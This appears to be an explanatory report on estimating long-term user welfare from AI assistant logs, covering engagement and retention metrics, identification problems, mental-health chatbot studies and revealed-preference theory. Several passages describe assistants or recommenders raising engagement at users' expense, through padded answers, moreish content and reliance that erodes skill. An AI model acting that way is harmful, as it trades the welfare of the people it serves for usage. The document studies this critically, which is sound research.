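# Estimating long-term user welfare from observed interactions with AI assistants

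## What is being estimated, and from what data

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests made in ordinary language. People use assistants to write code, draft letters, understand a diagnosis or get through a bad week. The companies that run them keep records of what each user typed, which answers they accepted or rated, and when they came back. Estimating long-term user welfare means using these records to work out whether the assistant improves the user's life or work over months or years.

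Estimating long-term welfare matters to developers in practice because they already train assistants on much shorter-term judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate or compare answers, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this method treats what users prefer in the moment as a reliable proxy for what benefits them over time (a proxy is a measured stand-in for something unmeasured). Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the original problem, which is partly why a better proxy is hard to find.

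### One log, two outcomes

A junior programmer wants to learn to work on her own. Each morning she pastes her first task into an assistant and asks for finished code. The code runs, and she gives it a thumbs-up. After a year, the log contains several hundred requests, nearly all with high ratings.

That log is consistent with both success and failure. She may read every answer before using it, work out why it takes the form it does, and rewrite parts of it in an editor whose contents never reach the assistant, so that by the end of the year she could do most of the work without help. Or she may paste the code in, close the task, and find during an outage that she cannot start. Harder requests would not distinguish these cases, because they could reflect either her learning or a manager assigning her harder tasks.

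Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, found something similar among 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open site for programming practice and contests, followed from 2018 to 2025. From their practice submissions, Yao built a "signature" of AI-style work, consisting of more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick debugging retries. Some of these users also appear on the rosters of two international contests that bar AI and supervise their finalists in person. Among users not on the rosters, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller, roughly 6% of the group's average gain. There was no clear association among users on the rosters. Among finalists in the university contest who had entered competitive programming in the AI era, a larger shift towards the signature beforehand was associated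 with higher team scores without AI, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

In Yao's interpretation, people who hand their practice over to AI look the same in the practice records as people who use it to practise harder, and the qualifying rounds filter out the first group. The study cannot confirm this directly, because Yao infers AI use from the pattern of submissions rather than observing it, and because contestants who qualify differ from everyone else in many ways besides how they use AI. Still, the association varied with facts about the users that are not in the practice records.

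The programmer's goal matters as much as her skill. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, counts reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. A second programmer with the same log and the same stagnant skill could be doing well because she is building a business and sees code only as a means to that end. Anderson and colleagues argue for an assistant mode optimised for long-term well-being but accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, which suits the business owner much better than the junior programmer.

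### The parts and the arrows between them

Some notation keeps these things apart. Most of it comes from Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*. At each step t:

- Sₜ is the hidden state: the facts about the user that matter for welfare and that no record contains, such as her skill, mood, reliance and goals.
- Oₜ is the observation, meaning anything the system records.
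- Aₜ is the assistant's action, for example a finished function or a hint.
- Rₜ is the immediate rating. It belongs to the record too, but it gets its own letter because so many methods lean on it.
- Uₜ is the reflective judgement: the user's verdict on that action at a stated later date, once she knows the consequences.

The arrows run from cause to effect:

```
Sₜ → Oₜ → Aₜ
(Sₜ, Aₜ) → Rₜ
(Sₜ, Aₜ) → Sₜ₊₁
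(Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₂, …) → Uₜ
```

The user's state affects what she types, and her message and the earlier history together determine what the assistant does. Her rating depends on the answer and on her state when she reads it. Her reflective judgement depends on how things turned out, so Talebirad and colleagues keep it separate from the rating and do not assume the system ever receives it.

Their model covers a single step, so it has no arrow from Aₜ to Sₜ₊₁. Over a year that arrow matters most, because it represents the assistant changing the user's state, which is what is being measured. If the programmer practices less because the assistant gives her finished code, she will be less skilled at the next step than she otherwise would have been. The next observation is then another request for finished code, and the record looks like steady demand for a good product.

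### Better than what, and by when

Let w(Sₜ) stand for how well the user's life or work goes at time t, by whatever standard the estimator has chosen, and let W be the total of w over a period of length T. The target is a difference:

```
Δ(T) = average W with assistant a − average W with alternative b
```

The alternative might be another version of the same assistant, a search engine, a patient colleague or nothing at all. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison between public policies. It scores each policy by the welfare a person accumulates under it, given how they actually behave, with later welfare discounted, and then compares the scores. Because the score depends on actual behaviour, an assistant that gives hints earns credit only for the hints that an impatient programmer uses.

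Δ has no definite sign unless T and b are both stated. For example, suppose finished code gives the programmer 10 units of welfare every month. Hints give her 7 in the first month and one unit more each month after that, as she learns. Working with no assistant gives her 5 in the first month and half a unit more each month after that.

| Period | Finished code | Hints | No assistant | Code minus hints | Code minus none |
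|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 24 | 16.5 | +6 | +13.5 |
| 12 months | 120 | 150 | 93 | −30 | +27 |
| 24 months | 240 | 444 | 258 | −204 | −18 |

For the first six months, an assistant that gives her finished code leaves her better off than one that gives hints. The two are equal at seven months, and finished code is worse from then on. Compared with no assistant, finished code leaves her better off until month 21. At twelve months, then, whether the assistant is good for her depends on what she would have used instead, since it is better than no assistant but worse than hints.

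Trials with real people have produced the same reversal. In one that Yao cites, a standard ChatGPT interface raised high-school students' mathematics practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on AI-free exams by 17%, while a tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), likewise found that participants' performance with AI overstated how well they then did alone. Such losses are not inevitable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

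Δ is an average because nobody can observe the same programmer living the same year both with and without the assistant. It can be near zero even if the assistant helps some users a lot and harms others a lot. Yao reports that junior patent lawyers who had worked with AI showed no average gain on a later task without it, but more of them scored either poorly or well than in the comparison group. Δ also adds up welfare over time, regardless of order, whereas some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even when the totals are the same.

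The estimate therefore depends on which period, which alternative and which people are chosen. Code that is better for the programmer may take her colleagues longer to review. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, according to which values, and how the benefits and harms are distributed.

### Three standards of welfare

We still need to specify what the function w measures. Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go well into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes each family and the standing objections to it.

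Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The view goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*. Jeremy Bentham, one of its best-known modern defenders, weighed experiences by their duration and intensity. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. By this standard, the best evidence would be reports of mood at many moments across many days. The emotional tone of messages is also evidence, and a thumbs-up is weak evidence. A programmer's thumbs-up at nine in the morning reflects her relief at that moment, but not her dread before an afternoon review where she must explain the code herself. The famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her being able to tell that they were false. Many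 people would refuse to plug in. A programmer who wrongly feels competent is in a milder version of the situation they are refusing. Hedonists have replies, though, and the encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing the view because of this one case.

Desire theories identify well-being with getting what one wants. Economists adopted them largely because choices can be observed, while pleasures are hard to compare across people. In its crudest form, the theory would treat the programmer's log as conclusive evidence that she benefited, because she wanted code and got it several hundred times. Derek Parfit objects by imagining a drug that is free, harmless to obtain and gives no pleasure, but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. A simple count of satisfied desires would make addiction to this drug a benefit. Defenders respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a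 whole, and by asking what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The programmer's wish to work alone then outranks her wish for code this morning, and her daily choice counts for less if she doesn't know how a year of pasting code affects her skill.

Stated goals and the reflective judgement U carry most weight when the target is informed preference of this kind, but they are still imperfect evidence of it. Nobody is ever fully informed, and after a year with the assistant the programmer may have stopped caring about working alone, in which case U reflects preferences that the assistant helped to change. Philosophers also disagree about whether informed preference determines what is good for a person. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count blades of grass. Some accept that this would be the best life for her,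 and others find that unbelievable.

Objective list theories name goods that benefit a person even apart from pleasure or desire. The usual examples are knowledge and friendship, and health and skill are natural additions. Relevant evidence includes a test of what the programmer can do unaided, her medical record, and the state of her friendships. Almost none of this appears in a chat log unless she mentions it or connects other data. But under this standard, a loss counts even if she neither feels nor suspects it. Critics call such lists elitist because they count things as good for people who do not want them. Some replies add autonomy to the list, while others argue that a theory of what is good for someone does not entitle anyone to impose it on her.

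Existing questionnaires do not correspond exactly to the three families. Anderson and colleagues recommend the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which measures how people judge their lives overall, and the PERMA Profiler, named for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means absorption in an activity, whereas in the study of AI assistants it usually means how much a person interacts within a visit, in messages or minutes. The profiler combines felt experience with items from an objective list, so a single total score depends on a decision about how much each should count.

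The standards agree for many users, but they disagree about a cheerful programmer who has stopped learning and does not know it. Her year went well if the standard is felt experience and badly if it is skill. If the standard is informed preference, the verdict depends on what she would say if someone showed her that she had stopped learning.

### Why a larger log may not help

Once the period, the alternative and the standard are fixed, some questions need only a large volume of data, which large assistants have. More data reduces sampling error. Suppose 80% of users like the junior programmer give finished code a thumbs-up. An estimate of that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points with a random sample of 100 such users, 0.4 with 10,000, and 0.04 with a million.

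If learners and non-learners leave logs with the same distribution, the logs can't show what share of those users are learning. A population with 10% learners would produce the same distribution of records as one with 90%, so a million logs would be no more help than a hundred. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term identification for this kind of problem in 1949. He imagined that the researcher already knows the probability distribution of the observations, which removes sampling error, and asked what would still be unknown. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, gives the modern definition, in which a quantity is identified if its value follows uniquely from what unlimited data of the available type would reveal, given the model. The model is the set of assumptions about how people behave and how the data came about, and Lewbel insists that even a pure experiment needs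 some.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, says that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can solve an identification problem. Lewbel gives a simple example of such data. If a coin flip decides who gets a treatment and everyone's outcome is recorded, the average effect is identified as the mean outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated. A company could run this experiment by randomly assigning programmers to receive either finished code or hints. But if it records only thumbs-up ratings, the experiment identifies only the effect on those ratings. To identify the effect on skill, someone has to test the programmers without the assistant or defend an assumption that links ratings to skill.

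Data can also narrow the range of possible answers without identifying a single one. If a quarter of users finish their usual work during an outage, and none of them has another assistant open, then at least a quarter can do that work without an assistant. The other three quarters might have been unable to, or might have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a lunch break.

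## What time spent and return visits reveal

Companies have long judged products by engagement (how much people use them) and retention (whether and how often they come back). Search engines are the nearest precedent for AI assistants, because people also bring them questions and usually leave without reporting how things turned out.

### Bing's ranking bug

During an experiment at Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads, which were more relevant by comparison. The bug therefore looked like an improvement on query share and revenue, the measures Bing's executives used to track the search engine's progress.

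To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

```
queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session
```

Total queries on Bing depend on the number of users, sessions per user, and queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, random assignment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change helped. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. A decrease is good only if users still complete their tasks, and Bing had no good way of telling where a task began or ended. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's chapter *Introduction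 and Motivation* describes a Bing criterion that weighs revenue against several measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

Clicks are as ambiguous as queries. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast at the top of the page and leave satisfied without clicking, while someone who searches for a rare symptom may leave without clicking because they saw nothing useful. Search researchers call the weather case "good abandonment", but a count of clicks doesn't distinguish it from failure. With an assistant, not clicking is normal, since the answer appears in the conversation and there is often nothing to click.

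Sessions per user can distinguish the two searchers, because the one who got her forecast will probably return tomorrow and the other may try a competitor. This only works if people have an alternative and can tell which service is better. Kohavi and colleagues expected bad results to drive customers to competitors over time, but an assistant that holds two years of someone's notes and preferences is harder to leave than a search engine.

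### When people stay longer than they want

Engagement can be misleading even when a platform works as intended. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness but relies on revealed preference, the inference that people prefer what they choose. In the paper's model, a person using a feed has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. Only system 2's gains and losses count as her welfare. System 2 decides whether she opens the feed. Once she is scrolling, if an item appeals to system 1, she goes straight to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays.

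The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is what she would get by spending the same time on something else.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that she carries on automatically.

A visit starts with a stretch that system 2 wants. It contains one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to an expected 1/(1−q) items. Each brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to grip system 1. This overrun contains at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, for an expected p/(1−p) items. These bring her no value and still cost her W each.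 If T is the number of items in a visit and S is her net utility, then:

```
E[T] = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)
E[S] = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)
```

If the expression for E[S] is negative, system 2 keeps her away, and both T and S are zero.

When p = 0 there is no overrun, and raising q makes visits longer and the user better off, so maximising engagement is a sensible way to help her. In Kleinberg and colleagues' second example, the platform can change only p. The table shows this example with illustrative values of W = 1, v = 4 and q = 0.5.

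| Moreishness p | Expected length | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6/7 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | no visit | 0 |

Raising p lengthens visits and lowers the user's utility. As long as her utility is above zero, the platform can increase engagement by raising p a little further without losing her. Engagement therefore peaks when her utility reaches zero and she would do equally well to stay away. If p rises any further, she quits, so a platform that tracks only visit length sees steady growth and then a sudden collapse.

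If moreish items are also somewhat more valuable, utility can rise before it falls, but engagement still peaks where utility is zero.

### Two feeds with identical visit lengths

Suppose one feed carries science lectures and another carries celebrity gossip, again with W = 1 and v = 4. These illustrative numbers come from the model, not from measurements of real feeds.

| | Lectures | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
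| Span q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items she wants | 5 | 2 |
| Items in the overrun | 1 | 4 |
| Expected length | 6 | 6 |
| Expected net utility | 14 | 2 |

The two feeds have the same distribution of visit lengths, not just the same average. In both, 10% of visits end after one item and 13% after two. The length of a visit is the sum of two random waiting times, minus one, where q governs one waiting time and p the other, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution of their sum unchanged. This is an identification problem of the kind Koopmans described, because even a million visits to each feed would produce the same histogram while utility differed by a factor of seven.

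Other data can distinguish the feeds. Utility can be rewritten as v/(1−q) − W × E[T], which is 20 − 6W for lectures and 8 − 6W for gossip. A user with better things to do, say W = 2, would still open the lectures but avoid the gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of users as well as the length of their visits, because long visits from a shrinking group suggest moreishness.

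They also suggest a short survey after some visits. If the answers measured utility accurately, ten-item visits would average about 24 for lectures and 0.3 for gossip. A prompt to take a break is also informative, because if many people leave as soon as they see one, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

Engagement and utility can also diverge without impulse, when people stay longer because the content takes longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose p = 0 and W = 1. If v = 4 and q = 0.5, a visit lasts 2 items and is worth 6. If the material is padded so that v = 2 and q = 0.8, the visit lasts 5 items but is worth only 5.

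Padding seems the more natural worry for an assistant. The junior programmer has to type each message, so the conversation doesn't continue automatically, although an assistant that ends every answer by offering another makes it easier to continue. An assistant that spreads one answer over five turns makes the conversation longer even if the user feels no urge to keep going. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. An assistant's answers clearly don't meet the equal-value condition, since they range from a corrected comma to a diagnosis that a doctor missed.

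### Use has a ceiling and value does not

Maximising engagement can serve users badly, even those with perfect self-control, when items differ greatly in value. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that repeatedly shows a user two items, from which she picks one or neither. Popular items are worth something to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people, but a small share p of users value them at (1−p)/p. If p = 0.01, for example, one user in a hundred values them at 99. Engagement is how often the user picks an item. When p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item.

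Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that starts by showing one item of each type and switches to popular items only if the user's choices suggest that she does not like niche items. When popular items are worth 1 and the platform discounts the future by 1% per period, this policy produces 0.12% less engagement and 53.4% more utility. Much of this asymmetry arises because engagement has a ceiling. In the model, a user who sees two popular items already picks one about 84% of the time, so finding something she loves can raise her engagement by at most 16 percentage points, while her utility can increase fifty-fold.

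Besbes and colleagues calculate the 53.4% in the limit where p approaches zero, so nearly all the gain goes to a tiny group who benefit enormously, and the size of the gain depends on how much the model assumes they benefit. The figure is therefore not a forecast. In simulations with other distributions of taste, the policy that maximised engagement still differed from the one that maximised utility when few users liked the niche items. The ceiling also applies to return visits, since someone who already opens an assistant every morning can't open it much more often after it saves her business.

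### Separating pull from benefit by the rate of return

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to recover utility from the times at which people return. Their idea is that content that merely grips someone may bring her back soon afterwards, but the effect fades quickly, while content that benefits her keeps bringing her back for longer. They write her rate of arrival at time t as:

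```
λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′)) ]
```

The sum runs over her past visits, each at a time t′. This model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. μ is her background rate of visits. Each past visit directly triggers an expected α₁ extra visits through its pull and α₂ through its benefit. The pull fades at rate β₁ and the benefit at the slower rate β₂. In most of their simulations β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, so after one unit of time the pull is down to 2% of its initial strength and the benefit to 37%.

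The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what she saw. The platform knows the features of every item and must estimate two sets of weights for each user, one for what grips her and one for what benefits her. If gossip is followed by a burst of visits the next morning and then nothing, the estimate of its pull goes up. If lectures are followed by a slightly higher rate of visits for weeks, the estimate of their benefit goes up. The platform can then rank items by estimated benefit alone.

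Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data from this process would determine both sets of weights under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different rates, the content must vary enough to reveal every weight, and what the platform shows at a given time must not depend on when the user previously visited. The researchers tested the method only on data they generated from the model itself. It recovered the weights well when β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and very badly when the two rates were equal.

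The proof yields a fast component and a slow component. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one is benefit, citing studies in which utility and long-term retention go together. They accept that some users may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet, and they leave long-term addictive behaviour out of the model.

The condition on content is a serious obstacle for assistants. A recommendation company picks the items on its platform, so it can make sure that they don't depend on past arrivals, but with an assistant the user picks the subject. A user having a bad week may write about it and also come back every night. The model would then treat the subject of her conversations as the cause of her visits, when the bad week caused both.

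### Benefit, habit and lost ability

Habit can also keep people coming back, whether or not they benefit. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users whose choices mix habitual responses, learned from past rewards, with planning towards goals. A recommender that maximised engagement drove most simulated users into addictive behaviour if most of the content was addictive for them. Those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Retention was therefore highest among the users who were doing worst. This is only a simulation, and Livella and colleagues built the harm of long sessions into it, but it shows that users can keep returning without lasting benefit.

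Lost ability is a harder case because the user need not be acting on impulse. Suppose a programmer gets 8 units of value from a session with an assistant, and in the same time she could do six small tasks alone. If each task is worth 1.5, working alone yields 9, so she has no reason to use the assistant. Then her employer requires her to use it for six months. Her skill declines, and each task she does alone is now worth only 1. When the requirement ends, working alone yields 6, so she chooses to keep using the assistant. Her voluntary use has risen from nothing to every day, while the value she gets from the same amount of time has fallen from 9 to 8.

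She is right to return, given what she can now do. Kleinberg and colleagues' formula would give the assistant a net utility of 8 − 6 = 2, because it takes W as given, even though the assistant has lowered W here. Agarwal and colleagues' method would probably count the effect as a benefit, because losing a skill makes her return more often for a long time. Δ requires comparing her with the programmer she would have been without the assistant, and neither method does this.

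People can also return to an assistant because they need help. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links people's chat histories to their scores on a depression questionnaire. People with higher scores used ChatGPT more late at night and returned to mental-health topics more regularly from month to month. Mental-health conversations made up 5.7% of their total, compared with 3.1% for people with lower scores. Frequent return in this case may be a sign that someone is unwell, whether or not the conversations help.

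### Evidence from mental-health chatbots

Makers of mental-health chatbots often ask their users to fill in symptom questionnaires, so this is one of the few areas where researchers can set usage records beside some measure of welfare. Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, studied Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support. They described each user by eight features of behaviour and used a clustering algorithm to sort similar users together. Five groups came out:

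| Group | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Early Dropouts | 52.2% |
| Weekly Users | 25.3% |
| Concentrated Users | 16.8% |
| Intensive Users | 4.1% |
| Power Users | 1.6% |

Among the 298 users who completed questionnaires at the start and after three weeks, depression fell by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.51) and anxiety by slightly more (d = −0.57). Social support rose by 0.22 among the 194 users who reported it. Depression improved more among heavier users. Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern among 23,813 users whose depression scores they predicted with a model. Predicted depression scores improved by 0.54 standard deviations for Power Users and 0.13 for Early Dropouts.

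These results are encouraging for Ash but weak evidence that using it more helps more. The 298 users are about 0.3% of those in the study. There was no comparison group, and people often look for help when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved anyway. Someone who starts to recover may also find it easier to keep using an app. In the larger sample, the model's errors could account for part of the gradient if they vary with how much people use Ash.

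Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different aspects of use were associated with different outcomes. One person can reach in an intense week the same total that another reaches over months of weekly visits. Session counts also leave out a user's sense of working together with the chatbot, which the researchers measured by questionnaire and which predicted improvement in depression.

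A smaller study of Ash suggests that usage can reveal little about any one person. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 users for four weeks. After adjusting for starting scores, active days, sessions and minutes all predicted life satisfaction, sleep and other aspects of daily functioning at the end, but the number of messages did not. Ten more active days were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and active days explained only about 1% of the variation left after accounting for starting scores. Everyone in the analysis had stayed long enough to answer at week four, and half had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days, so the study provides little evidence about people who leave early. Hull and Stamatis, who worked on both studies,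 are employees of Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

People may leave early because the assistant helped them or because it didn't. In an earlier pilot of Ash, reported in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), participants averaged 3.17 sessions a week during a six-week study period and 0.46 a week from then until the sixth month. That drop is consistent with participants recovering or giving up.

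Other studies found the opposite association. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* reports that, among users of another chatbot, those who came for short sessions spread evenly over time had the worst depression and anxiety, while those who came for long sessions on fewer days had the mildest. A survey covered in MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* also found stronger depression symptoms among people who used AI more often.

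This need not contradict the results for Ash. The Ash studies track how people changed over several weeks, while these two compare different people at one moment, and the people who feel worst could both visit most and improve most. But a company with only visit counts could not tell whether its most frequent visitors felt worse than others, were improving, or both. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* similarly cautions that its own high return rates may mean that users who had hoped to build skills came to rely too much on the chatbot instead.

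The direction of the relationship between use and benefit can differ between two outcomes for the same users. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* reviews 33 studies. In one, people who completed eight or more of their weekly check-ins with a chatbot improved their exercise more than others did but improved their diet less, though the estimates were imprecise. In another, the people whose stress fell most used the chatbot relatively little but felt a strong working bond with it.

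Random assignment gives a cleaner test of whether a more engaging product does more good. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a therapy app that uses generative AI with a digital workbook. Symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. Participants who engaged more also improved more, but the researchers describe that link as correlational. People who are motivated to get better may engage more with whatever they are given.

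### When the assistant works alone

All these measures depend on the assumption that using the product takes up the user's time, which fails for an assistant that carries out whole tasks. Suppose a programmer writes one instruction, and the assistant spends an hour finding a fault, changing six files and running the tests. The log contains one message from her whether she uses the result or finds it useless and does the work herself. A conversation of thirty messages might come from a large project that is going well or from a user making the same correction thirty times.

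Session length is no easier to interpret than message counts, because it includes time when the user is away, such as at lunch. Kleinberg and colleagues subtract W from the user's utility for every item she views, to account for what she gives up while she scrolls. If an assistant works unattended, she gives up almost nothing, so an hour-long session may take up an hour of her time or only the thirty seconds she spent writing the request.

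Return visits become less informative too. A user who trusts the assistant may put a whole day's requests into one instruction and so visit less often. She may also set up a weekly report that runs by itself, which adds activity to the log without her deciding to come back. If the assistant notifies her when it finishes a task, she may return only because of the notification.

Kohavi and colleagues wrote that they would have counted tasks per user if they had had a good way to identify tasks. Tasks are easier to identify when people hand over whole tasks to an assistant, and padding and lunch breaks would not affect a count of completed ones. But working code would count the same for the business owner, who wanted only the code, as for the junior programmer, who wanted to learn how to write it.

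## Inferring goals from choices

Visit counts and session lengths measure how much someone uses an assistant, but their choices within a session provide more detail. If an assistant offers a junior programmer either finished code or a hint and she takes the code, the log records both the option she chose and the one she rejected. Revealed preference theory, a long-standing theory in economics, describes what can be inferred from such records.

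### From "chosen" to "better"

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by utility, which nobody could observe. Paul Samuelson wanted to do without it. Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* describes the theory he proposed in 1938, which used only observable terms and assumed that people behave consistently. Under this assumption, someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another will not buy the other basket when she can still afford the first.

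Suppose an assistant charges 2 credits for finished code and 1 for a hint, and a user has 12 credits a week. In the first week, she buys 4 pieces of code and 4 hints. Then the two prices swap, and she buys 8 pieces of code and 2 hints, although she could still have bought her old basket for 12 credits. This implies that she prefers the new basket. Her choices are consistent, because the new basket would have cost 18 credits at the old prices, which was more than she had. If she had bought 2 pieces of code and 5 hints after the swap, her choices would have been inconsistent, because she could have bought that basket for 9 credits in the first week but chose the other one.

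By 1948 Samuelson had a method for using a person's purchases to build her indifference map, which shows the baskets she ranks equally. If her choices are consistent, they are enough to build the map and predict what she will buy next. But according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, which also requires assuming that what she chooses is better for her. Someone who takes Parfit's addictive drug every morning chooses consistently, but her choices don't show that the drug makes her better off.

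Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two justifications for inferring welfare from choices. The first is that choices reveal a person's true objectives and so guide us to her welfare. The second is that welfare is defined by choice, so choices don't have to reveal anything behind them. Bernheim and Rangel take the second view, which Bernheim traces to the origins of revealed preference. This view suits researchers who judge welfare by what people choose, but those who judge it by felt experience or skill still have to argue that a choice benefits the person who made it.

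### Turning choices into a number

People's choices vary from day to day, so statistical models add noise. Let finished code be worth u_C to the programmer plus a random shock, and let a hint be worth u_H plus another shock. On each task she takes whichever is worth more at that moment. If the shocks follow a distribution called the type I extreme value, her choices have the logit form, where P is the probability that she takes the code:

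```
P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_C − u_H))
u_C − u_H = ln( P / (1 − P) )
```

If she takes the code on 80% of tasks, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of code. At 50% it would be zero, and at 95% about 2.9.

The number gives only the difference in value between the two options, so both could be excellent or both nearly worthless. Its unit depends on the size of the shocks, so a more erratic programmer with the same average values would get a smaller number. The estimate also depends on the shape of the noise. An 80% share implies a gap of 0.76 standard deviations of the noise under the logit and 0.84 if the noise is normal. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, confirm that choices identify utility differences in this static setting, but only after the researcher has fixed the distribution of the shocks.

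Developers already use a formula of this form, the Bradley–Terry model, as a standard way to infer rewards from people's comparisons of two answers. Shirali (2025) points out in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* that this use of the model assumes users' preferences are consistent.

### What the programmer would have to know

We can read 1.4 as a benefit to the programmer only if we assume that she knew she could have a hint, that she correctly understood what each option would do for her, and that she chose according to the preferences that count towards her welfare. Each of these assumptions can fail when someone uses an assistant.

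Most assistants answer a request for code with code, without offering tutoring alongside it. If there is a tutoring mode, it may be in a settings menu. A programmer who has never found it takes code on 100% of tasks, so the formula estimates that her preference for code is infinite. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, she is choosing from a different set of options than the one she actually has.

A user who asks for finished code may know that she could ask for hints instead, but misjudge their value. Finished code is easy to follow, so she may read it and conclude that she could have written it. Experience won't necessarily correct her, because after a year of finished code she still hasn't seen what a year of hints would have done. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people perfectly forecast the consequences of every option, which they call a strong assumption. They note that people can't learn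 from their own experience where an option leads if they never take it.

Or she may understand both options and act on a preference she would disown. Suppose she asks for a hint, and the assistant gives one, then offers to write the rest. Her team meets in five minutes, and accepting takes one keystroke. Like the scrolling user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she may carry on without deciding to.

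The shocks in the logit model can account for mistakes that go either way, but not for a mistake that a user keeps repeating. Suppose a hint is really worth 0.5 more to her than code, but the morning rush adds 1.9 to the appeal of code. She will take the code 80% of the time, and the formula will estimate that code is worth 1.4 more to her than a hint.

### One behaviour, opposite goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a person's goals from her behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without further assumptions, no number of choices, across any range of tasks, is enough to separate what she wants from how poorly she pursues it.

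Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases, habits and lapses as well as her reasoning. Her behaviour, or policy π, is therefore p(R). They assume the observer knows π completely, including what she would do in situations she has not yet met, so more data could add nothing.

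Take a programmer who always accepts finished code. At least three accounts fit her exactly:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Code | Takes what she wants most |
| Hints | Takes what she wants least |
| Neither | Takes code regardless of what she wants |

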